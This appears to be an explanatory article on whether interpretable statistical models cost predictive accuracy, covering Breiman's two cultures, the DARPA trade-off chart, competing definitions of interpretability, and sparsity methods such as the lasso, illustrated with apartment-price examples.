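# Interpretability and Accuracy in Statistical Models: What Makes a Model Interpretable, How It Is Measured, and Whether It Costs Accuracy

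## Why are interpretability and accuracy thought to conflict?

A statistical model is a rule that an analyst estimates from data to predict an outcome or to learn how that outcome depends on other things. Banks use such models to judge whether a borrower will repay a loan, and hospitals to judge how likely a patient is to fall ill again. People who rely on a model want accurate predictions, and they often also want to know how the model produces them. A model is interpretable if its own form lets a person follow how the inputs become a prediction, although researchers disagree about what that takes. Many statisticians and computer scientists believe that accuracy and interpretability conflict, so that more accurate models are usually less interpretable.

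### Fitting data and predicting new cases

Suppose an analyst has a table of 500 apartment sales. Each row is one apartment, and the columns give its floor area, its age, its distance from the city center and its price. Data of this kind, in rows and columns where each column is a variable with its own meaning, are tabular data. A regression model predicts a number, here the price, from the other columns. A simple one might be:

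price = 50,000 + 3,000 × area − 800 × age − 5,000 × distance

With area in square meters, age in years and distance in kilometers, the formula predicts a price of 224,000 for a 20-year-old apartment of 70 square meters, 4 kilometers from the center. Software sets the formula's four numbers to make its predictions as close as possible to the recorded prices.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce every price in the table, including prices distorted by accidents such as a seller being in a hurry, and still do badly on the next apartment. This failure is called overfitting. To detect it, the analyst fits the model to 400 of the sales and scores it on the other 100, which gives its held-out accuracy. When data are scarce, analysts use cross-validation, in which they split the table into, say, ten parts, hold out each part in turn and average the ten scores.

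Two measures are common for predictions of a number. Write y for a true value, ŷ for the prediction, ȳ for the average of the true values and n for the number of cases. The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical size of a miss, in the units of the outcome, and counts large misses heavily:

RMSE = √( Σ(y − ŷ)² / n )

R² compares the model with a forecaster who always guesses the average:

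R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

If three held-out apartments sold for 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 and the model predicted 220,000, 290,000 and 370,000, the RMSE is about 21,600 and R² is 0.93. A perfect model has an R² of 1. R² can fall below zero on held-out data, which means that guessing the average price for every apartment would have been better.

Other models predict a category, such as whether an apartment will sell within a month. The simplest measure of their accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Another is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 on average for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. If two apartments that sold within a month get scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two that took longer get 0.5 and 0.2, the model ranks the faster-selling apartment higher in three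 of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

### The main types of model

- Linear regression predicts with one weighted sum of the inputs, as in the apartment formula. Logistic regression passes such a sum through an S-shaped curve, so that the result is a probability between 0 and 1.
- A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the area exceeds 60 square meters. Each path ends in a prediction.
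- A random forest consists of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree learns from a random resample of the rows and can use only a random few of the variables at each split. The forest's prediction is the trees' average or their majority vote.
- Gradient boosting also combines many trees, usually small ones, but grows them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left.
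- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum and bends it through a fixed curve.
- A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers have trained in advance on many tables. As *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the procedure, the user supplies the known rows together with the new ones, and a single pass through the network yields the predictions, with no training on the new table.

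For years, gradient boosting was the default choice when only accuracy on tabular data mattered. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that tabular foundation models have now overtaken it on the standard benchmarks. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's newest model ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and the rest of the top ten are either other foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on very large tables and on tests where the new cases come from a later period or an unfamiliar group. The Prior Labs model has 220 million adjustable numbers, compared with four in the apartment formula. Rankings like this make the conflict look obvious, even though they don't show how much the methods differ in accuracy.

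### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

A seller who has the linear formula can check every step from floor area to price, but nobody can do that with 500 trees. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin applies the term "black box" both to a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and to one that its owner keeps secret. A four-term formula is therefore also a black box if a company refuses to publish it.

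An analyst can give people some understanding of a model's predictions either by choosing an interpretable model from the start or by training a black box and then using a separate method to explain what it does. The second approach is called post-hoc explanation. One post-hoc method fits a small decision tree to the black box's predictions. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, it lets analysts interpret an opaque model without any loss of predictive performance.

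An explanation of a black box may be wrong about how the model works. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any useful explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that reproduces nearly all of the model's predictions may rely on different variables. If older apartments cluster near the city center, a black box might predict their prices from their distance to the center while the explanation uses their age.

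The basic argument for a trade-off is that requiring a model to be interpretable restricts the form it can take. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable machine learning* that this leaves fewer candidate models, which can lower predictive accuracy. The best model in a restricted class cannot be more accurate than the best model in a larger class that includes all the same models. Suppose that an apartment's price falls with age until the building is old enough to count as historic, and then rises. A forest of decision trees can capture this reversal, but a linear model with a single weight on age cannot.

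This argument is correct, but it applies only to the best possible model in each class. An analyst with data on 400 sales can only estimate that model, and the larger class leaves more room for overfitting. It follows that a restriction can reduce accuracy, but data are needed to determine how often it does so in practice.

### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known statement of the conflict comes from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped develop decision trees and then random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided the users of statistics into two cultures. Members of the "data modeling" culture assume that a particular kind of process, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, generated the data. They estimate its parameters, check the fit and draw conclusions from the coefficients. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown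 and look for any algorithm that predicts well on held-out cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which flourished mainly among computer scientists.

Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from data models describe the model and not nature, and that the usual checks are too weak to expose a bad model. In a simulation with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Breiman preferred to judge models by their predictions, and wrote that by this standard "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability but an A+ for prediction.

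The evidence was a comparison of a forest with a single tree on ten datasets. The forest had the lower held-out error on all ten. It cut the error from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. These results are good evidence that forests are more accurate than single trees, but much weaker evidence that interpretability and accuracy conflict in general, because the single tree was the only interpretable model compared, and the digits are images, whose individual pixels have no meaning of their own.

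Breiman's medical example compared a random forest with logistic regression on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression on all 19 variables was wrong 17.4% of the time, and the forest 12.3%. To find out which variables mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose, an early post-hoc explanation method. It identified two variables that were near substitutes for each other. Logistic regression on just one of them was wrong 15.7% of the time, so simplifying the regression removed about a third of the forest's advantage. With so few patients, all of these differences amount to a handful of cases.

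Breiman still thought understanding was worth pursuing. He advised finding the most accurate model first and then extracting information from it, because an inaccurate model is a poor guide to nature however easy it is to read. He also criticized simple models because many different ones often fit the same data about equally well.

### The replies

In one of several replies printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox of Oxford, whose model for survival times Breiman had criticized, mostly disputed the goal. Cox accepted that a purely empirical black box may be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where the future closely resembles the data. But researchers often need predictions under changed conditions, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Cox argued that these predictions require some understanding of the underlying process, and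 that success in predicting held-out rows of the same table is a poor guide to how well a model will make them.

Brad Efron of Stanford wrote that the paper looked, at first and second glance, like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He also questioned the evidence, arguing that new methods always look better than old ones because it is easy to choose favorable examples without meaning to, or to put less effort into tuning the dull old standard. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones, and that prediction alone is seldom enough. The post office needs only the right address from a scrawled envelope, but the hepatitis researchers also wanted to understand the disease.

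The most direct challenge to the conflict thesis was published alongside it and came from Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company. The company's scorecards divide each variable into ranges, give each range a weight and add up the weights. Hoadley's scorecard, with 27 variables and 162 weights, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on held-out data. This was a single dataset, reported without error figures by an employee of a firm that sells scorecards, and it is debatable whether a person can take in 162 weights. Still, in this case a simple additive model was no less accurate than a more complex one.

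In a rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox that data models are useful when the mechanism is well known, or when data are too scarce for anything else. He replied to Efron that science moves from simple to complex, noting that physicists accept general relativity although Newton's equations are easier to understand. Twenty years later, in *The Two Cultures*, the statistician Robert Kass (2021) still sided largely with Cox and Efron. He credits Breiman with important observations but objects that cross-validation assumes new cases are statistically equivalent to the test data. That assumption suits many business and technological uses, but Kass calls it "staggeringly strange" in most of science.

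### The trade-off chart

Many people know the conflict thesis from a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and interpretability or explainability on the horizontal axis. Model types lie along a falling line or curve, from neural networks at the top left to decision trees or linear regression at the bottom right. The most famous version comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which used it to introduce a program on explainable AI. Rudin cites the program's funding call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), as the source of the chart. The program's manager, Gunning, presented the chart to prospective applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the day after the call appeared.

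The graph is not based on data. Gunning's slides label it "Explainability (notional)", meaning that the placement is illustrative. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha also call the graph notional, though they write that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Turek's later DARPA slides, *Explainable AI*, keep the label. Rudin, who calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, objects that neither axis has a unit and doubts that it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

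The chart's history helps explain why it came to look like a finding. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) trace the ordering to a 2013 textbook by James and colleagues, which described a trade-off between interpretability and flexibility, the range of shapes a model can take. Later versions replaced flexibility with accuracy, although a flexible model may overfit and so predict new data poorly. Herm and colleagues found several versions in the literature that broadly agreed, and report that nobody had validated any of them on real data or with users.

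They then compared five model types on two medical datasets. On tabular data from 303 heart patients, cross-validated accuracy was 63% for linear regression, 74% for a decision tree, 78% for a random forest, 82% for a support vector machine (which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both) and 84% for a deep neural network. That is close to the order in the chart, but only linear regression differed significantly from the rest. It was also a weak representative of linear models, because logistic regression is the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome. On brain scans, the neural network was clearly more accurate, at 89% against 66% for the next best model.

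The results matched the chart's horizontal axis, interpretability, less well. When about 100 medical students per dataset rated how well each model's predictions were explained, random forests scored about as high as single trees, and linear regression scored no higher than the support vector machine. An earlier study by the same group, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), used four datasets and also found a much less gradual trade-off than the chart implies, one that varied with the application. Such ratings measure how good an explanation seems to people, which may differ from how well they can follow the model. The students saw a drawing of a tree for both the forest and the single tree, which Herm and colleagues suspect is why the two scored alike.

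## What makes a model interpretable?

Researchers have proposed many definitions of interpretability without agreeing on one. The choice of definition affects the debate about accuracy, because a model can be interpretable under one definition and a black box under another. Three models of apartment prices show the differences. Suppose the analyst now has records of 100,000 sales.

- The small regression is a weighted sum of five variables: floor area, age, distance from the center, number of rooms and floor number.
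- The large regression is also a weighted sum, but of 500 variables, including details such as the distance to each school in the city.
- The deep tree reaches each price through 12 yes-or-no questions. Every answer leads to a different next question, so the whole tree contains 4,095 questions and 4,096 possible prices.

### The model, the prediction and the world

Someone who asks for an interpretable model may want to understand the whole model, one of its predictions, or the part of the world that the data describe. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global interpretability, which means knowing a model's general patterns, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision. They expect global interpretability to matter for science and for detecting bias, and local interpretability to matter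 when, for example, a rejected loan applicant wants a justification.

A seller can read the 12 questions behind the deep tree's price for her apartment in a minute, but she learns almost nothing from them about how the tree prices other apartments. The large regression uses the same weights for every apartment, so anyone who understood one prediction would understand them all, but each prediction has 500 parts, which makes even one hard to take in.

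Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and a person can do the first without the second. Murdoch and colleagues recount a case in which researchers predicted deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model that adds up separate effects of single variables and pairs of variables. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the asthma patients in the data died less often only because hospitals had treated them aggressively. The researchers could follow the model, and they found that it would be a bad guide to who needs a hospital bed.

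Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss Sullivan's argument that scientists can learn about the world from a model they barely understand. Sullivan holds that the obstacle is uncertainty about how the model relates to its subject, so even an opaque neural network that identifies melanoma can improve scientists' understanding of melanoma if that uncertainty is low.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

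Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three ways in which a model can be transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to contemplate the whole model at once. Lipton takes this to mean working through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The small regression qualifies, since it needs five multiplications and a sum. The large regression needs 500 multiplications, and few people could keep track of its weights.

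The deep tree is harder to classify. Lipton points out that a tree's size can grow much faster than the path from its first question to a prediction, and suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's size and one on the work needed to make a prediction. The deep tree needs at most 12 comparisons for any apartment, so it does about as well as the small regression on work, but its 4,095 questions make it worse on size than the large regression, which has 500 weights.

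A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. All three models can be decomposable. A weight of 3,000 per square meter makes sense no matter how many other weights the model has, and so does a question about whether a building is more than 40 years old. A model is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Lipton also warns against trusting the apparent meaning of a weight, because the weight can change sign when the analyst adds other variables.

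Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Fitting a linear model provably leads to a single solution, however many variables it has, as long as none of them duplicates the others. The usual method of growing a tree repeatedly picks the split that most reduces the error. This method is easy to describe, but it does not guarantee the best possible tree. The guarantees for training deep neural networks are much weaker.

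Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable. What counts as a reasonable time to work through a model is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that a very large model would fail any reasonable standard. A linear model with enough variables, or a tree with enough levels, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as neural networks that work on nearly raw data. In earlier work on clinical records, Lipton and two colleagues found that linear models approached a neural network's performance only by losing decomposability. An analyst who reports that a linear model matched a black box should therefore also report what the linear model's variables were.

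### Räz's degrees of interpretability

Räz, a philosopher of science, agrees that interpretability is not one thing, but he thinks that it comes in degrees and that people can say clearly what it means for a given model. He studies "functional interpretability", which is how well a person grasps the whole function from inputs to predictions that a trained model computes. A person can grasp a function by changing an input and watching the output, drawing a graph, or reading the formula.

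Linear models and trees work differently. In a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A tree divides the range of possible apartments into regions and assigns a price to each. The price in one region gives no information about the price in the next, so a reader has to start from the overall division and work down. Räz looked for a mathematical property that could explain why both kinds of model are interpretable and found none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and their predictions can both rise and fall as a variable increases. The only functions in both families are constants, such as a model that predicts the average price for every apartment.

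He then identifies four dimensions along which interpretability varies. It falls as a model has

- more input variables,
- more parts, such as non-zero weights or splits,
- more complicated curves for single variables, and
- more, or more complex, interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

The small regression does well on all four dimensions. The large regression does badly on the first two and perfectly on the last two, since all its effects are straight lines and none interact. The deep tree may use only a few variables, but it has thousands of parts, its predictions move in jumps, and the effect of one variable can depend on the answers to 11 other questions. Räz doubts that any single score could combine the four dimensions. For example, a score based on interactions would penalize a tree with three questions about three variables, even though such a tree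 is easy to follow.

This answers part of Lipton's argument. Räz grants that people find a linear model harder to understand as the number of variables grows, but replies that this is true of every kind of model. He also grants that weights are fragile, but regards that as a problem with using the model to understand the world. He comes close to Lipton's position on trees, arguing that only small ones are interpretable because a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite table perfectly. He contrasts trees with linear models, which he says intrinsically do not overfit. That claim is reasonable for five variables and thousands of sales, but a regression with 500 variables can reproduce all the prices in a table of 400 sales.

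### Audience and task

Lipton's and Räz's definitions describe a model and a generic reader, while Murdoch and colleagues consider a specific reader. They define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genetic model.

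The five weights of the small regression describe that model exactly, so their descriptive accuracy is perfect. But if historic buildings gain value with age, the single weight on age misrepresents the market, and an exact description of a wrong model is of little use. A list of 500 weights describes the large regression just as exactly, but most buyers would learn nothing from it. The analyst could show them only the ten largest weights, or only the top few levels of the deep tree, which would increase relevancy but reduce descriptive accuracy.

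This notion is much wider than transparency. Murdoch and colleagues count post-hoc explanation as a form of interpretability, so a random forest can yield an interpretation if some method describes it faithfully enough. But they keep a separate category for models that "readily provide insight into the relationships they have learned", which is closer to what Lipton and Räz have in mind.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. Their definition doesn't specify those terms, which they want experiments to determine. In 2017 they complained that researchers mostly assumed they would know interpretability when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation.

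- In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Appraisers might use each of the three apartment models to find mispriced listings, and researchers would count how many they caught. An important baseline is how well people do with explanations that other people have written.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without expertise, do a simplified task. They might predict a model's output for a new apartment, or say what would have to change for the model to reach a given price.
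- In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use no human subjects and compute a formal proxy, such as the number of weights or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy.

The levels could easily give different results for the deep tree. People might predict its output for a single apartment without trouble and still fail to notice that it undervalues a whole district. Proxies don't settle whether the tree is more interpretable than the large regression, because the regression's 500 weights and the tree's 12 levels have no common unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise the same problem about comparing a model that uses few variables with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples that the model compares with new cases).

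They also argue that a system doesn't need to be explained if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long use has shown that it can be trusted. Software that sorts mail by postal code is one example. People need interpretability when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, for example because they cannot list every way it could be unsafe or unfair. Whether a model is interpretable also depends on how much time the user has. A scientist who can spend days on a model could perhaps make sense of the large regression, but a nurse at a bedside could not.

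### Constraints chosen for each domain

Rudin holds that there cannot be an all-purpose definition, because interpretability is specific to a domain. Usually, in her account, an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or that respects what experts know about the subject. They may know, for instance, that a prediction should never fall as a certain variable rises, or that the laws of physics rule out some results. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express this as an optimization problem:

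minimize (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model, zᵢ is one of the n training cases, and the loss measures how badly f predicts that case. The constant C sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up for a lower penalty. Suppose the penalty is the number of variables, and the average loss is 0.110 for the small regression and 0.080 for the large one. If C is 0.0001, the totals are 0.1105 and 0.130, so the small regression has the lower total. If C is 0.00001, they are about 0.110 and 0.085, so the large one does. A constraint instead rules models out altogether. For example, the analyst might exclude any model in which extra floor area lowers the price.

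The formula does not specify the penalty or the constraint. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare these with measures of accuracy, which also differ between fields and which nobody could list completely. For tabular data, the penalty or constraint usually includes sparsity, meaning that the model uses few variables or parts. For photographs it usually doesn't, since an image classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. The researchers accept that a solution to the problem may still not be interpretable enough to use. They also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose complete calculations people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data. The small regression would be fully interpretable, while the other two models would be partially interpretable at best.

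With a definition this flexible, analysts may pick whatever constraint their favorite model already satisfies. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) reduces this risk by counting a model as interpretable only if it meets every requirement set by experts in the industry. Insurers could then check a model against a fixed list, although experts in another industry might reject the same model.

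*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form rather than of the particular values of its parameters. But full understanding also requires access to the model, published code and parameters, and documentation. A simple model that its owner keeps secret therefore can't be fully understood, and it also fails Rudin's test.

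Other researchers still hope for a general formal definition, but they too define interpretability relative to a user. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) requires, among other things, that the user can correctly predict the model's outputs, that the model's variables mean the same to the user as in the model, and that the model belongs to a class the user can reason about. For someone who can reason only in linear terms, the large regression meets the last condition but the deep tree does not, even though the tree's outputs are easier to work out. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) reports that directly verifying a condition of this kind is computationally intractable. As of June 2026, *The Standard Interpretable Model* still described the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

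### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to the three apartment models, the main definitions give these results:

| Definition | Small regression | Large regression | Deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability by size | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton, simulatability by work per prediction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lipton, decomposability | Yes | Yes, if every variable has a clear meaning | Yes, on the same condition |
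| Räz, grasp of the whole function | High | Reduced by the number of variables | Low |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Yes, if it predicts well | Depends on the audience | Depends on the audience |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Depends on tests with users | Depends on tests with users | Depends on tests with users |
| Rudin, Chen and colleagues | Yes, if it suits the domain | Partly at best | Partly at best |

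Nearly everyone would consider the small regression interpretable. Of the other two, the tree is better for a reader who wants to follow one prediction, and the larger regression is probably better for one who wants to understand the whole model. Labels such as "linear model" and "decision tree" are therefore too coarse for judging whether interpretability reduces accuracy. If a study counts every linear model as interpretable, a regression can use all 500 variables to compete with a black box, but a study that requires simulatability must use far fewer and is more likely to find a loss of accuracy.

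### Krishnan's case against the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that disagreements like these reflect a problem with the concept itself. Krishnan says "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property is the right formal definition of it. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Krishnan thinks they should discuss those goals directly, because focusing on interpretability treats one possible solution as if it were the problem. A tax office that suspects a price model of undervaluing one district can compare predictions with actual sales there without understanding any of the model's 500 weights.

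Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. In a summary of the argument, Pedeferri (2021) compares giving a causal account of a neural network's output to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks for the reasons behind your answer. The distinction applies to simpler models too. A seller can use the deep tree's 12 questions to see how it arrived at her price, but not to judge whether the price is fair. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

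Räz replies that variety does not make a concept ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different propositions by different methods, yet they can check whether a given proof is acceptable. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), he proposes reducing the ambiguity by specifying which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. Beisbart and Räz add that people care about different aspects of a model, but that whether someone has properly addressed a given aspect is a matter of objective fact.

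They also respond to the claim that interpretability is only a means. They write that it may have value of its own and that, even if it doesn't, it may be useful for many purposes, as money is. The comparison is most convincing when people cannot list the possible problems in advance. Testing the pneumonia model on held-out patients would not have exposed its error about asthma, because the asthma patients among them had received the same aggressive care. A special test would have worked only if someone had already suspected asthma. The researchers found the error by inspecting the model's separate parts. Krishnan's advice is better suited to a known concern, such as discrimination against a particular group, where comparing the model's errors across groups is more informative than reading its weights.

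## Is a model with few variables interpretable?

The small and large regressions of apartment prices are both weighted sums, so the small one is easier to follow only because it has fewer variables. For tabular data, researchers therefore often use sparsity as a working measure of interpretability. Counting a model's variables is easy, but it is less clear what a reader can conclude when a model includes one variable and leaves out another.

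### Counting the parts of a model

For a linear model, sparsity is the number of coefficients (weights) that are not zero. If β₁, …, βₚ are the coefficients of p candidate variables, the count is

‖β‖₀ = the number of j for which βⱼ ≠ 0

A variable with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the prediction, so the analyst can delete it. For a decision tree, analysts usually count the leaves, which are the end points where the tree gives a prediction. For a list of if-then rules, they usually count the rules.

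Counts like these can serve as the penalty in the optimization problem that Rudin, Chen and colleagues use to define interpretable models. Their version for trees minimizes the average loss plus C times the number of leaves. The usual method of growing a tree can miss the best one because it never revises a bad split. On one small test problem, it produced a 16-leaf tree that classified 69.4% of the test cases correctly. A newer algorithm that optimizes the whole tree found a nine-leaf tree that classified 73.2% correctly. One example is not enough to tell how often this happens, but a small tree may do poorly because of the algorithm that built it rather than its size.

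### Best subset selection and the lasso

An analyst who wants a linear model with at most k variables can state the problem directly. This is best subset selection:

minimize Σ(y − ŷ)² subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k

Finding the best subset of variables is difficult because 30 candidate variables already have more than a billion possible subsets. According to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017), statisticians long thought the problem unsolvable for more than 30 or so variables. In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder showed that modern optimization software could handle hundreds or even thousands.

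The most popular alternative is the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed as a way to get short models without the instability of subset selection. It limits the total size of the coefficients instead of their number:

minimize Σ(y − ŷ)² subject to Σ|βⱼ| ≤ t

The same solutions come from adding a penalty to the average squared error, which is easier to work with:

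minimize (1/n) Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

A larger λ gives smaller coefficients and usually fewer nonzero ones. The analyst normally chooses λ by cross-validation, after standardizing the variables to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without standardization, the penalty on floor area would depend on whether it was measured in square meters or square feet. With 500 rows and 100 variables, a laptop finds the solutions for 100 values of λ in less than a hundredth of a second.

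Nothing in the lasso formula mentions the number of variables, yet many of its coefficients come out as exactly zero. The reason is easiest to see when the standardized variables are uncorrelated, because each coefficient then has its own separate problem. If b is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give, with no penalty, the lasso chooses the β that minimizes

(b − β)² + λ|β|

Let λ be 1 and b be 0.3. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduces the first term by about 0.006 but adds 0.01 to the penalty, so β stays at zero. If b is 3.0, the same step reduces the first term by about 0.06, which is more than it adds to the penalty. Raising β further keeps lowering the total until β reaches 2.5, where another small step would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the first term. In general, the lasso moves every coefficient toward zero by λ/2, which is 0.5 here, and sets it to zero if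 it was already smaller than that.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squares of the coefficients instead. A step from 0 to 0.01 then costs only 0.0001, so it is always worth taking, and ridge regression almost never gives an exact zero. For four variables, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.0 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
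| Lasso, threshold 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Best subset, cut-off 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.15 |

Tibshirani also gives a geometric explanation, which covers correlated variables. On a chart with one coefficient on each axis, the pairs that satisfy the lasso's limit form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The solution is the point where an ellipse of equal error, growing outward from the least-squares estimate, first touches the diamond. This point is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. For ridge regression, the region is a circle, which has no corners.

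The lasso and best subset selection keep the same two variables in this example but give them different coefficients. Best subset fits the existing data more closely, but the lasso's smaller coefficients may predict new cases better because they reflect less of the noise. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the lasso generally predicted better when the outcome was mostly noise, and best subset when it was mostly predictable. They consider the noisy case more realistic because, in their experience, models of noisy observational data more often reach an R² of about 0.2 than of 0.5. The relaxed lasso, which averages the lasso's coefficients with least-squares coefficients for the same variables, predicted best overall. An equal average here would give 2.75 and 0.95. Shrinkage also affects how the model is interpreted, because the lasso's coefficient of 2.5 is deliberately smaller than the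 least-squares estimate of 3.0.

### Does the "magical number seven" support sparsity?

Rudin argues that sparsity is a useful measure of interpretability because people can handle at most 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. The number comes from a lecture by the psychologist George Miller, which he published as *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). The article, one of the best known in psychology, reviews three kinds of experiment.

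- In judgment tasks, people had to identify a stimulus by its position on a scale. Listeners could reliably tell apart about six pitches or five levels of loudness.
- In memory tasks, people repeated back a list they had just heard. They managed about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five random English words.
- In counting tasks, people saw a pattern of dots for a fifth of a second. They made no errors with up to five or six dots.

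Miller limited the first result to stimuli that vary in only one respect. When tones varied in six respects, such as pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could tell about 150 of them apart. He also argued that the limits on judgment and memory differed in kind, and suspected that the recurrence of seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

The memory limit applies to "chunks", the units that a person already finds meaningful. One psychologist trained himself to group binary digits and could then repeat 40 in a row. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, uses the example of FBICIAUSA, which is nine items to some people but three to anyone who recognizes the abbreviations. Later research puts the limit closer to three or four when people have to attend to all the items at once. Miller told Cowan in a 2000 email that he had occasionally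 had to respond to people who over-generalized his conclusions, apparently without having read the article.

The article therefore does not support a limit of seven variables. None of the experiments involved a model, and participants could not look back at what they had seen or heard, whereas someone reading a printed formula can. The number of variables can also differ from the number of chunks. An appraiser may think of floor area, rooms and bathrooms together as "size", while a newcomer has to consider each one separately. The article supports only a weaker claim, that people can think about only a few unfamiliar things together. This limit matters most to people who use a model from memory, which Rudin, Chen and colleagues say practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice often must do. It is one reason for scoring systems with small whole-number points.

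Other arguments for sparsity do not depend on psychology. A short model is easier to check, and it is easier to work out how changing one input would change a prediction. People also have fewer chances to enter a wrong value. Rudin considers a commercial model for predicting re-offending that can need more than 130 inputs. If people mistyped 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs would contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five.

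Even so, Rudin, Chen and colleagues do not think a sparser model is always more interpretable. They cite earlier research which found that people resist representations that seem too simple for a complex subject. A loan officer, for example, might prefer a larger model that combines several small ones, such as one for length of credit and another for past defaults. They also accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

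### Unstable choices of variables

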